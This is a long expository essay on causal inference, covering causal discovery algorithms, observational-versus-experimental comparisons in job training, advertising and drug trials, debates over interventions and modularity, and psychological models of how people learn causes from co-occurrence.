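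Intervening on a controlled system can be confusing too. A candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat senses the candle's heat and runs the furnace less. A person who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might search the furnace for a part that detects candles. It is more useful to change something that should affect the temperature. If the temperature stays the same, something is probably keeping it there, and the next step is to find out what else changed.

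### Hidden causes and small samples

PC also assumes that no confounder is missing from the records. Sometimes a missing one can be detected from the data. Suppose dust and pollen both cause sneezing, pollen and chlorine both cause itchy eyes, and nobody measured the pollen. Dust is independent of itchy eyes, so by step 4 sneezing is a common effect of dust and itchy eyes. Chlorine is independent of sneezing, so by the same step itchy eyes are a common effect of chlorine and sneezing. Sneezing and itchy eyes would then have to cause each other, which no loop-free graph of the measured variables allows. This contradiction points to a hidden common cause.

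However, the pollen's influence could be detected only because the records included dust and chlorine. Without those, the records would show only that sneezing and itchy eyes go together. Other algorithms allow for hidden confounders from the start, but they have far more graphs to choose between. Jahn and colleagues show that for such graphs the average number of equivalents grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables, even when every graph is weighted equally. Equivalent graphs can then differ in which variables are directly linked, as well as in the direction of the arrows.

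In practice, tests of independence also give wrong results. If the direct effect of exercise on weight were −0.39 instead of −0.4, faithfulness would hold, but the correlation between exercise and weight would be 0.01, and detecting it would take roughly 40,000 people. Weak effects cause the same problem even when nothing cancels. In a chain whose two links each have a correlation of 0.1, the correlation between the ends is also 0.01, while the two causes of a common effect have a correlation of zero. PC has to distinguish these cases to orient the arrows. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because PC uses the links it has already removed to decide where the arrows point.

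### The causal hierarchy theorem

A better algorithm could make fewer mistakes, but it would still need assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in their causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose someone draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over all possible models of the measured variables. With probability one, another model matches it on every question about seeing but differs on some question about doing. The same holds between doing and imagining.

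Ibeling and Icard (2021) state in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the distribution of the observed variables never determines every effect of intervening on them. If the variables do affect one another, a rival model can produce the same distribution without any of those effects. In the rival model, a single hidden variable sets all the observed variables at once, in whatever combinations the data require, so intervening on one would not change another. The hidden variable plays the same role as the gene in the tarless example, which accounted for the whole association between smoking and cancer, but it accounts for the associations among all the measured variables.

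Experiments can sometimes settle what would have happened otherwise. If X is a coin toss and Y copies it, experiments show that Y matches X every time, so we know what Y would have been in each case had the coin landed the other way. This works only because the copying never fails.

The theorem concerns the class of all models, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. An analyst who can rule out some of the models may get an answer. In the front-door example, the graph ruled out enough models to determine the effect of smoking. In the car example, assuming faithfulness and no hidden confounders still left one arrow undecided.

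People disagree about whether PC finds causes "from correlations alone". Pearl says this is impossible, and on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2018) he cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in – no causes out". But PC's assumptions are about causal systems in general, so a person could accept them without knowing anything about cars. Accepting them requires much less than supplying a finished graph, though the thermostat example shows that even these assumptions can fail.

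### Direction from noise

Several methods try to determine the direction of causal arrows when the independences in the data don't settle it. They all need some further asymmetry between cause and effect, which the shape of the noise distribution can provide.

If we roll a die, toss a coin, and add 1 to the roll when the coin lands heads, the roll affects the total. For every roll, the total is equally likely to be the same number or one higher, so the noise does not depend on the cause. If we instead treat the total as the cause, the noise does depend on it, because a total of 4 could come from a roll of 3 or 4, while a total of 1 could come only from a 1 and a total of 7 only from a 6. If we assume that an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise, only the direction from roll to total fits.

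If the cause and the noise both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the effect is linear, a model with cause and effect swapped fits equally well. So these methods need noise that is not normal or a nonlinear effect.

They also need the assumption about noise to be true. Imagine that the temperature of a tank has seven levels, with the lowest and highest half as common as the others. A gauge shows either the correct level or one below it, with equal chances, but its scale runs only from 1 to 6. At level 1 it always shows 1, and at level 7 it always shows 6. The gauge reading and the tank level then have the same joint distribution as the die roll and the total, respectively. Someone using the method would therefore conclude that the gauge reading affects the tank's temperature. Real instruments and questionnaires often have scales with upper and lower limits, so this kind of error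 is plausible in practice.

### Mechanisms that vary separately

Another idea is that how a cause comes about usually has nothing to do with how it produces its effect. Suppose it rains on 25% of days in one town and 50% in another, and in both towns the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If we treat rain as the cause, only the chance of rain differs between the towns, whereas if we treat wet pavement as the cause, every number differs. The chance of wet pavement goes from 30% to 50%, and the chance of rain given wet pavement goes from 75% to 90%. The first description is more natural because the link from cause to effect is the same in both towns.

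Heckerman's paper contains an early version of this idea. He treats the mechanism connecting whether a car starts to whether it moves as a full list of what the car would do in each case. Normally the car moves only if it starts, but if a parking attendant has put a restraint on a tire, it stays where it is either way. Heckerman shows that methods for learning merely probabilistic networks can also learn causal ones if the user adds some assumptions, including that the mechanisms are independent of one another. He also concedes that mechanisms can be dependent. For instance, the rainier town might have built better drains because of the rain, and then the link between rain and wet pavement would also differ between the towns.

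Comparing towns in this way amounts to finding an experiment that nobody planned. In *A causality post, for no particular reason*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines intelligent beings who never act and only want to predict what happens next, and asks whether they would ever develop a concept of cause and effect. Radford Neal answers in the comments that they would. They would see grass get wet from rain, buckets and hoses, and grow better afterwards each time. "Water makes grass grow" explains this more simply than a separate association for each source of water. Boaz Barak adds that they could wait for any experiment to happen by itself, though perhaps for an exponentially long time. Both answers seem right to me but incomplete. The beings in Neal's example would be misled if people used the hose only after spreading fertilizer.

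### Does the true graph compress the data better?

Simplicity is another reason to prefer one graph over another. A graph with its probabilities summarizes data, and the true graph often gives the shortest summary. For example, suppose that whether a car starts depends on its battery and its fuel, and that each of the three variables is either yes or no. The true graph needs six probabilities: one for the battery, one for the fuel, and four for starting, one for each combination of its causes. A graph that puts starting first needs seven: one for starting, two for the battery given starting, and four for the fuel given both. The true graph is shorter, though both reproduce the data perfectly and their predictions differ only for interventions.

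This version works better with limited data than a series of yes-or-no tests. Including an unnecessary number adds only about half of log₂ n bits for n cases, or about 7 bits for 10,000 cases, while leaving out a real dependence adds some bits for every case. So with enough data, the shortest summary includes the real dependences and omits the rest.

Counting the numbers each graph needs doesn't show whether the battery affects the headlights or the reverse. Either direction needs three numbers, one for the cause and two for the effect. For starting, counting favors the true graph over the backward one because battery and fuel are independent, which is the same fact the PC algorithm used.

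It also fails where PC fails. In the exercise example, both graphs fit perfectly, but the false one has two arrows and the true one has three, so the false graph gives the shorter summary. The true graph needs a direct effect of exactly −0.4 to match the other two effects. Such a coincidence would usually be suspicious, but it is much less so in a thermostat or in a body that evolved to keep its temperature steady.

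### How many correlations are usable?

Gwern argues in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* that correlations reflect a usable causal link much less often than people expect. People tend to think of three explanations for a correlation between A and B: A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. Giving each a third of the probability makes a causal link look likely. But "something else" covers any number of possible common causes, and Gwern conjectures that as causal networks get larger, correlated pairs multiply faster than pairs in which one variable affects the other. The essay also cites a 1987 comparison of statistical estimates with randomized results for two job programs. None of the 12 estimates for one program came close to the randomized results, and 4 of 12 did for the other.

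Ilya Shpitser, one of the inventors of the ID algorithm, replied with a more formal version. A affects B if a path of arrows leads from A to B. The two are associated if any open path joins them. Every path of arrows from A to B is also an open path, but there are many more open paths, although Shpitser did not know of anyone who had worked out the exact numbers.

Shared causes, especially unmeasured ones, make causal pairs rare among associated pairs. If one variable affects ten others and nothing else is going on, 55 pairs are associated but only 10 are causal. A dense network, despite its many paths, does not by itself make causal pairs rare. If ten variables are all directly linked to one another, each of the 45 pairs is causal in one direction. Density does make the size of a correlation a bad guide to the size of an effect, and Shpitser notes that a weak causal link often occurs alongside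 a much stronger association from a hidden common cause.

Some causal links produce no correlation at all, because opposing effects cancel out. Shpitser accepts that a distribution drawn at random would almost never be unfaithful in this way, but adds that "Nature does not pick randomly" and suggests biological feedback as a possible source of such cancellation.

Gwern also holds that in large enough datasets everything correlates with everything. If this extended to conditional associations, PC would have no links to remove. For ten variables, it would return all 45 links and no arrows, and 3,628,800 graphs would fit. Real networks are probably not that dense. Gwern remarks that most variables in them have no direct link to each other, and that everyday tasks such as catching a ball involve fewer causes than medicine or economics does. In those simpler settings, people can also watch the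 order of events and try things for themselves, which gives them information about causal direction that a table of correlations leaves out.

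## Where the formal method's assumptions fail in practice

Using a causal graph, whether it comes from an expert or an algorithm, requires further assumptions. The data must include the confounders, the action must be one definite change that does not alter the other mechanisms, and influence must run in only one direction. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) review these and several other assumptions, explaining what each makes possible and where it fails. They think structural causal models suit fields such as medicine and economics, where experts have already chosen which variables to measure. They are more doubtful about everyday life, where people face an open-ended stream of events with no predefined set of variables.

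### Unrecorded confounders

Adjustment can estimate the effect of an action from observational data, but only if the data include enough variables to block every back-door path. Suppose y = βx + δz + noise, and nobody recorded z. A regression of y on x then gives β + δγ on average, where γ is the slope of z on x. The error δγ can be any size, and more data do not shrink it. Lange and Kording describe the assumption that no such z exists as an approximation or "a convenient fiction".

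Researchers can measure the error in an observational estimate when someone has also run an experiment. They set the experimental control group aside, estimate the effect using other records, and compare the two results. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work program, which gave up to a year of job training to people with very poor prospects, such as former prisoners and women on welfare. Random assignment decided who got a place. According to the experiment, the training raised later annual earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and adjusted for their differences with the regression methods of the day. The new estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, as if the training had reduced earnings. Testing how well each model fitted the data did little to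 help choose among the models.

The people in the surveys were very unlike the trainees. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two surveys. A linear regression handles this gap by extending a straight line from well-paid workers down to people who hardly worked. The back-door formula doesn't extrapolate in this way. It needs P(y|x,s), which here describes the outcomes of untrained people with the same characteristics s as a trainee, and the term is undefined if there are no such people. Statisticians call the requirement that they exist "overlap".

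In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to show that the method could work after all. They took the men whose earnings records went back two years, estimated each man's probability of being a trainee from his recorded characteristics, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar probabilities. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect for this smaller group, which was $1,794.

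Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with newer methods, including several based on machine learning. Before any adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in the larger survey. After adjustment, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. But with the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original, larger group of men, most estimates were negative even after Imbens and Xu restricted the comparison to similar people.

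The earlier success may therefore have been partly luck, and Imbens and Xu show how a researcher could suspect this without an experiment. They estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, but every method produced a large negative estimate. The future trainees were already earning less than survey members who looked the same in the data, perhaps because of an unmeasured trait. This test isn't conclusive, because the missing confounder could be the 1975 earnings themselves, which the main analysis adjusts for. When Imbens and Xu ran the test on a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which had six years of earnings from before each win, they found no sign of a hidden confounder.

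Imbens and Xu adjusted for only ten characteristics. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tests whether richer records would solve the problem, using over 5,000 characteristics. Its data are 663 comparisons from advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7 million users each. In every experiment, Facebook had randomly chosen some users who would never see the advertiser's ad, so the true effect can be calculated.

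Gordon and colleagues ignored those users to imitate an ordinary campaign. They compared the remaining users who saw the ad with those who happened not to, and adjusted for age, interests, past activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's forecasts of who would respond. One method matched users with similar probabilities of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted what each user would do. The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which an ad raised the number of people who took some action.

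| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison did, but even the better one estimated the median lift for final steps at nearly five times its true size. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. An auction decides which ad fills each available space, and it favors users who seem likely to respond, according to the latest predictions. Facebook constantly revises these predictions and doesn't keep the details of each auction. People who spend more time online also see more ads and buy more regardless of the ads.

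In do-calculus terms, the graph contains an unrecorded confounder with arrows to both seeing the ad and buying. Given that graph, the ID algorithm would have returned no formula for the ad's effect. The error came from assuming that 5,000 features would block the path through the confounder, not from the calculus.

Medicine has a better record, at least for carefully chosen questions. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss describe RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team found patients who would have qualified, compared those starting the drug with those starting an alternative, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. They publicly registered each plan before looking at the groups' outcomes. The correlation between the trial results and the database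 results was 0.82.

Matching brought the estimate from the insurance claims data much closer to the trial result. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had heart attacks and similar events at 0.87 times the rate in the comparison group. The claims data gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching, which would be a much larger benefit, and 0.82 after it.

Agreement depended heavily on how well the data could reproduce the trial. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though they made this division only after the main analysis. Close imitation can be difficult because, for example, ordinary medical practice has no placebos and patients outside trials tend to stop taking their drugs sooner. A mismatch may therefore mean that the trial and the database study answered different questions, which Wang and Schneeweiss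 say is hard to distinguish from chance or leftover confounding. In IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, treatment reduced flare-ups to 0.85 times the comparison rate, while the claims data gave a ratio of 1.13, an apparent harm.

Most of the trials had already reported, so a skeptic might suspect the team of steering toward known answers. For the two that had not, the predictions were close. The team predicted 0.91 for the first, which found 0.98, and 1.35 for the second, which found 1.28 but was too imprecise to prove much. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Real-world answers for patients up against the clock*, the team has now made such predictions for more than half a dozen trials.

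The successes differ from the failures mostly in whether the records contain the reasons some people got the treatment and others didn't. The number of variables matters much less, since about a hundred were often enough for the drugs and 5,000 were too few for the ads. A doctor choosing between two drugs for the same illness relies largely on diagnoses and past treatments, which also appear in insurance claims. Facebook's auction relies on predictions that nobody stores. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a separate bidding system, kept the details of each bid, and recovered the experimental effect of an ad.

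But the drug results are probably better than a typical database study would achieve, because Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose main confounders they could measure. They therefore tested what happens when the assumption is already plausible, without testing how often it is plausible.

### Actions with more than one meaning

Even with every confounder on record, P(y|do(x)) assumes that "set X to x" describes a single change, so that it makes no difference how anyone brings it about. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use an invented example about cholesterol to explain what happens otherwise. One kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease, and another, HDL, prevents it. Researchers who don't know this measure only the total. With the probabilities in the example, the population looks like this:

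| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

People with medium total cholesterol have an average risk of 61%. But setting somebody's total to medium gives a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high afterwards. The 61% is a weighted average of these two risks, so it is not the right prediction in either case.

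A randomized trial of a drug that produced high HDL and low LDL would show a risk of 10%. Doctors could not tell from that result that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce a risk of 80%.

The ambiguity can also cause errors in a causal search algorithm. In the example, HDL causes a second disease as well. Given records of the diseases and total cholesterol, an algorithm that treats every intervention as unambiguous gives the answer that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this second disease. But raising the total by raising HDL would increase the rate of the disease from 20% to 90%. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous interventions, the answer changes from "none" to "can't tell", and so do three other answers in the same example.

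Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. If the risk of heart disease were 10%, 30% or 80% for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of how much of it was HDL, every way of setting the total to a given level would have the same effect on that risk. The risk of the second disease would still depend on which kind of cholesterol had changed. So an intervention can be well defined for one effect and not for another.

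The same issue arises in studies of obesity. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that studies of obesity and death rates don't specify the interventions they are comparing. Diet and exercise might bring a person to the same body mass index but lead to different chances of dying. The economist John DiNardo, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *john dinardo hates freakonomics* (2008), cites the diet drug Redux. It caused heart problems, and the consensus was that these were due to the drug's side effects rather than the weight loss. DiNardo concludes that it makes more sense to ask about the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than about the effect of obesity.

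In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that do(obesity = x) stands for an imaginary, minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves all other mechanisms intact. The expression does not specify a means of making the change or require that any human could make it. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure in a tire. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how tire pressure affects the ride. Doctors also discuss the effects of high blood pressure without specifying how it became high.

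Pearl adds that such quantities are useful even when nobody can act on them directly. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't directly stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking, because it is a biological fact that holds in many countries, while people's response to advertising varies by country. If obesity had no effect on anything a person cared about, they could turn down a new weight-loss pill without waiting for a trial. This last argument assumes that the pill only reduces weight, which wasn't true of Redux.

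Pearl's reply works for the tire because the ride depends only on the pressure, regardless of how the tire reached it. It also works for Redux, because the drug affects the heart by its own route, and an analyst can draw a separate arrow for that without changing the effect of weight. But it doesn't work for total cholesterol, because even an all-powerful experimenter setting the total to medium would have to choose between high HDL and high LDL.

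Pearl grants that body mass index is only a rough stand-in for obesity, which would ideally be represented by a list of many factors, and that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" produces a range of outcomes instead of one. He maintains in *Causation without Manipulation* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2015) that causal questions like these always have a definite answer relative to a given model, and that doubts belong to the stage of building it. That is true, but a model with a single variable for total cholesterol also gives a definite answer, and that answer is wrong for at least some ways of changing the total. The remaining dispute is whether a variable such as obesity is detailed enough, which depends on the facts about obesity.

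### Changing one mechanism at a time

The formula for do(x) assumes that someone can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest, a property philosophers call modularity. In Lange and Kording's example, turning on a hose makes the ground wet but doesn't alter the way rain makes it wet. Modularity, which the do-calculus requires, allows people to predict the result of an action nobody has tried from what they know about the undisturbed system.

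The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that many systems are not modular. One of her examples is the carburetor, which mixes fuel and air in older car engines. To save space, engineers design a single chamber whose shape governs several causal relations, so reshaping it to change one relation also changes others. Lange and Kording state the general objection that people often find it useful to divide a system into parts even when no physically possible intervention could change just one of them.

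Suppose, for example, that fuel = 2 × airflow and power = 3 × fuel, and that the shape of the chamber determines both the 2 and the 3. An airflow of 10 gives 20 units of fuel and 60 of power. An engineer who wants 40 units of fuel reshapes the chamber so that the 2 becomes a 4. If the second equation stayed the same, the power would be 3 × 40 = 120. But if the new shape also changes the 3 to a 2, the power is only 2 × 40 = 80.

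Suppose the engineer leaves the chamber alone and adds extra fuel until there are 40 units. The second equation still holds, and the power is 120. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, who defended modularity in a 1999 paper, can appeal to cases like this. Their condition requires only that some intervention on a variable, within some range of values, leaves the other equations intact, not that every action that changes the variable does so.

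Hausman and Woodward also hold that modularity is part of what it means for mechanisms to be distinct, and for people to be able to use causes to control their effects. If nothing could change the amount of fuel without also changing how fuel produces power, describing these as two mechanisms would be a mistake, and a correct set of equations would not separate them.

This account describes well what a causal model should be like, but it comes close to making modularity true by definition. Someone with an actual model still has to find out whether it is correct. An engineer can check this for the carburetor. For a brain or an economy, it may be unclear whether the equations describe separate mechanisms or just divide up the data in a convenient way.

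Cartwright has a related objection about policy. A government usually wants to know what would happen if it actually adopted a measure, and the measure may change many things besides its target, some of them unforeseen. Pearl answers that the do-calculus can also handle actions that change several variables, if the model describes them. In the carburetor example, the analyst can add the shape of the chamber as a variable, with arrows to both fuel and power, and treat the redesign as an intervention on the shape. This solves the problem only if the analyst already knows what the shape affects.

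Even a perfect experiment can easily miss how a program's effect changes when everyone takes part. LaLonde's $886 is the earnings gain from training a few hundred men while employers went on hiring as before. Part of that gain may have come from the men being better prepared than other applicants. If every job seeker took the course, that advantage would disappear, and the program would raise earnings by less than the experiment suggested.

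### Influence that runs both ways

Training more workers changes wages, and wages affect how many people seek training. A causal graph without loops cannot represent this feedback, but excluding loops lets an analyst order the variables from causes to effects, split the joint distribution into one factor per variable, and use d-separation to find which variables are independent.

Prices and demand are the standard example of a loop. Suppose that buyers at a fish market want 100 − p crates a day when the price is p dollars, and that sellers offer 20 + p crates. The price moves until these match, which happens at $40 and 60 crates. Suppose also that demand is 10 crates higher than usual on half of all days and 10 lower on the others. Calm or rough seas raise or lower the sellers' offer by 10 crates in the same way, independently of demand. There are then four equally common kinds of day:

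| Demand | Seas | Price | Crates sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Calm | $40 | 70 |
| High | Rough | $50 | 60 |
| Low | Calm | $30 | 60 |
| Low | Rough | $40 | 50 |

Price and sales are uncorrelated here, although buyers respond to the price. When the price is $50, buyers buy 60 crates, the same as on an average day. But if the city fixed the price at $50, they would buy only 50 crates on average, because the price would be $50 on days of low demand too.

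A cyclic model, which allows loops, can represent this market with one equation for how buyers respond to the price and another for how the price responds to buyers and sellers. As in a loop-free model, the intervention do(p = 50) deletes the price equation and leaves the one for buyers, which gives 100 − 50 = 50 crates.

Despite the loop, an analyst can also learn the buyers' response from records, because the seas affect buyers only through the price. On calm days the price averages $35 and the market sells 65 crates; on rough days the price averages $45 and the market sells 55. So a $10 higher price reduces sales by 10 crates, which matches the buyers' equation. The seas serve here as what economists call an instrumental variable. The method fails if the seas also affect buyers in another way, for example if fewer people shop in a storm.

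Cyclic models, however, lack some guarantees that acyclic models have. Equations in a loop may have no solution, as with x = y + 1 and y = x, or infinitely many, as with x = y and y = x. An intervention can create one of these problems in a model that previously had a single solution. The joint distribution of a cyclic model also no longer splits into one factor for each variable. And d-separation can imply that variables are independent when they aren't, so in general the analyst has to use a more conservative test that finds fewer independences.

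Another way to deal with loops is to give every variable a date. This week's price affects next week's supply, which affects next week's price, and no arrow runs backward in time. Lange and Kording point out that structural causal models usually describe systems that have settled into a steady state, and dated variables can reveal whether a system settles at all. Suppose the fish sellers base their offer on last week's price, and ignore the daily ups and downs. Then

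this week's price = 100 − (20 + last week's price) = 80 − last week's price

If the price starts at $50, it alternates weekly between $50 and $30 and never reaches the $40 that solves the original equations. If the sellers responded half as strongly, offering 40 + p/2 crates, the price would go from $50 to $35, then $42.50, then $38.75, and eventually settle at $40.

Using dated variables also requires dated records, taken often enough to separate causes from effects. In the market where the price swings between $50 and $30, someone who recorded only four-week averages would see a constant price of $40 and no sign that one week's price affects the next.

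The do-operator also requires a causal graph that is fixed before the intervention, because an intervention can only delete arrows from it. Some arrangements of dominoes don't meet this requirement. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, imagines a robot that arranges dominoes, chooses one and pushes it. Lange and Kording adapt the example to a closed ring in which each domino can knock over either of its neighbors. Pushing a domino clockwise makes every arrow between neighbors run clockwise, and pushing the same domino the other way reverses them all. Each run has a valid loop-free graph, but which graph it has depends on the intervention.

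Dated variables, one for each domino at each moment, help here too. Whether a domino is falling depends on its own state and its neighbors' states a moment earlier, and a single graph of these dependences covers every possible push. So Lange and Kording go too far when they write that such examples frustrate any attempt to use a single structural causal model, and they describe the same remedy themselves for two colliding balls. Their better objection is that the remedy is cumbersome. A ring of 20 dominoes over 100 moments takes 2,000 variables, and people don't think about dominoes that way.

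Cohen instead makes the graph depend on the state of the dominoes. The robot's actions, such as moving a domino or choosing which one to push, change that state, which determines what knocks over what. Cohen also asks when an action counts as an intervention on a single mechanism, and notes two properties of such interventions. Their order makes no difference if they target separate mechanisms, such as removing one domino and putting a barrier somewhere else. When two interventions target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one, as when the robot puts a domino in one place and then moves it. A robot could test both properties by trying the actions, without being given a graph. But Cohen mostly sets aside what the robot can't observe, and unobserved causes are the main reason for having a do-calculus.

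People don't seem to find the ring difficult. They see which domino is pushed and work out the rest. Lange and Kording think that people generally reason this way, building a small causal model for the situation at hand, often by analogy with similar objects. Lange and Kording would judge such a model by whether it is good enough for the person's goals, and care less about whether a method is guaranteed to find the true one. The change is modest, because a model can be good enough for prediction and useless for action. In the fish market, the rule that sales don't depend on the price gives correct forecasts until somebody fixes the price.

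## How people judge causes from how often things occur together

Most experiments on causal learning use the simplest case, with one possible cause, one effect and no confounder. Participants might play a doctor who reads the records of fictitious patients one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and recovered. After 20 to 100 records, participants rate how well the drug works, usually from 0 to 100. Such tasks give people little prior knowledge to draw on, so they typically need tens of cases to reach a confident answer (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009, *Theory-Based Causal Induction*).

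The records reduce to four counts:

| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cause present | A | B |
| Cause absent | C | D |

The obvious measure of the relationship is the difference between the two rates of the effect:

ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|not c) = A/(A + B) − C/(C + D)

Without a confounder, the effect is as probable when people observe the cause as when they intervene to produce it, so ΔP equals P(e|do(c)) − P(e|do(not c)), the average effect of the cause on the people in the table. A confounder can make ΔP differ from this average effect and even have the wrong sign, as it did for the drug that looked harmful.

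### Learning from one case at a time

People who see the cases one by one may not keep four exact counts in their heads. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a learning rule that needs no counts, to explain how animals learn that, for example, a tone signals a shock. Each cue has a strength, V, and after every case the strength of each cue that was present changes by

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

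Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. ΣV is the total strength of the cues that were present, which serves as a prediction of the outcome. The change in a cue's strength is larger when the outcome is more surprising given that prediction. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

Suppose αβ is 0.2 and there are two cues, the drug and a "background" that is always present. The first patient takes the drug and recovers, so both strengths rise from 0 to 0.2. The second patient also takes the drug and recovers. The prediction was 0.4 and the error 0.6, so both strengths rise by 0.12 to 0.32. The third recovers without the drug, which raises only the background, to 0.46. After a fourth patient takes the drug and recovers, the drug's strength is about 0.36, although all four patients recovered, including the one who didn't take it.

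This false impression fades as more untreated patients recover and the background's strength approaches 1. The two strengths together then predict too much recovery, so the drug's strength falls. In the long run, the prediction errors average out to zero. The background's strength then equals the recovery rate without the drug, and the two strengths add up to the rate with it, so the drug's strength equals ΔP. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proves this for a wide range of experiments, assuming that learning is equally fast from cases with and without the outcome. People also often know that one event accompanies another without causing it, as dinner accompanies sunset, and Cheng points out that a single strength can't represent this.

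### Causal power

ΔP is the same for a rise from 80% to 90% as for a rise from 10% to 20%. But in the first case, only 20 people in a hundred would have lacked the effect without the cause, and the cause changed the outcome for 10 of them, or half. In the second case, 90 would have lacked it, and the cause changed the outcome for 10, or one in nine. Cheng proposes that people try to estimate this proportion, called causal power, which is the probability that the cause, when present, produces the effect independently of all other causes.

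To derive it, Cheng groups all other causes of the effect into one background cause and makes four assumptions:

- The cause produces the effect with probability p, and neither it nor the background ever prevents the effect.
- The cause and the background act independently, so one is no more likely to succeed when the other does.
- Their powers do not depend on how often they occur.
- The background occurs equally often with and without the cause.

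Let g be the probability that the background produces the effect in a given case. Without the cause, the effect can come only from the background, so P(e|not c) = g. With the cause, the effect occurs if either of them produces it. Adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both succeed twice, so we subtract those once:

P(e|c) = p + g − pg

Replacing g with P(e|not c) and solving for p gives

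p = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not c))

So nobody needs to know what the other causes are or how strong they are. The two cases with the same ΔP now come apart:

| Effect with cause | Effect without cause | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |

For a cause that prevents the effect with probability p, the effect occurs only if the background produces it and the cause fails to stop it. Then P(e|c) = g(1 − p), and

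p = −ΔP / P(e|not c)

A pill that lowers the rate of headaches from 90% to 80% has a preventive power of 0.11, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% has a power of 0.5.

The fourth assumption stands in for the absence of confounding. If the background produces the effect with probability g₁ when the cause is present and g₀ when it is absent, then

ΔP = p(1 − g₁) + (g₁ − g₀)

and a cause with no power at all can have a positive ΔP. The second assumption sounds similar but concerns how the causes act once they are present, not how often they occur together. Cheng notes that the best way to satisfy the fourth is to manipulate the cause, as in a randomized trial.

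One of Cheng's examples shows that the fourth assumption excludes intermediate causes as well as confounders. Suppose breast-feeding mothers are more absent-minded than other mothers, but they also sleep less because they get up at night to feed the baby. Lack of sleep, the background cause, is then more common among breast-feeding mothers, so ΔP doesn't give the causal power of breast-feeding. But breast-feeding causes the lost sleep, which is therefore an intermediate step, and do(breast-feeding) would make mothers more absent-minded.

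People seem to take other causes into account when they can see them. In an experiment by Barbara Spellman that Cheng reviews, two possible causes each had an overall ΔP of zero, but among cases without the other cause, one had a ΔP of 0.33 and the other −0.33. Participants rated the cause with the positive ΔP more positively, as they would if they held the other cause constant. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same ratings, so the result doesn't show which account is right.

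Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, shows that Cheng's theory amounts to a causal graph with the "noisy-OR" equation, in which each cause has its own independent chance to produce the effect. With this equation, we can use causal power to answer questions at Pearl's third level, such as how likely it is that the drug would have cured an untreated mild patient who stayed ill. If the drug never hurts anyone, that probability equals the drug's causal power, which is 50%.

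The same equation explains why some tests are useless. Cheng describes an allergy test in which a doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared on every scratch, including those without food, because she was allergic to scratching. ΔP was zero for every food, but the equation gives 0/0, so the test couldn't show that any of them was harmless. Tests of prevention have the same problem when the effect never occurs even without the treatment, as when a researcher tests a headache pill on people who have no headaches. Cheng reports that participants in such experiments say they are uncertain if they have that option, and otherwise choose a rating near the middle. ΔP and the Rescorla-Wagner rule both give zero, so neither explains these responses.

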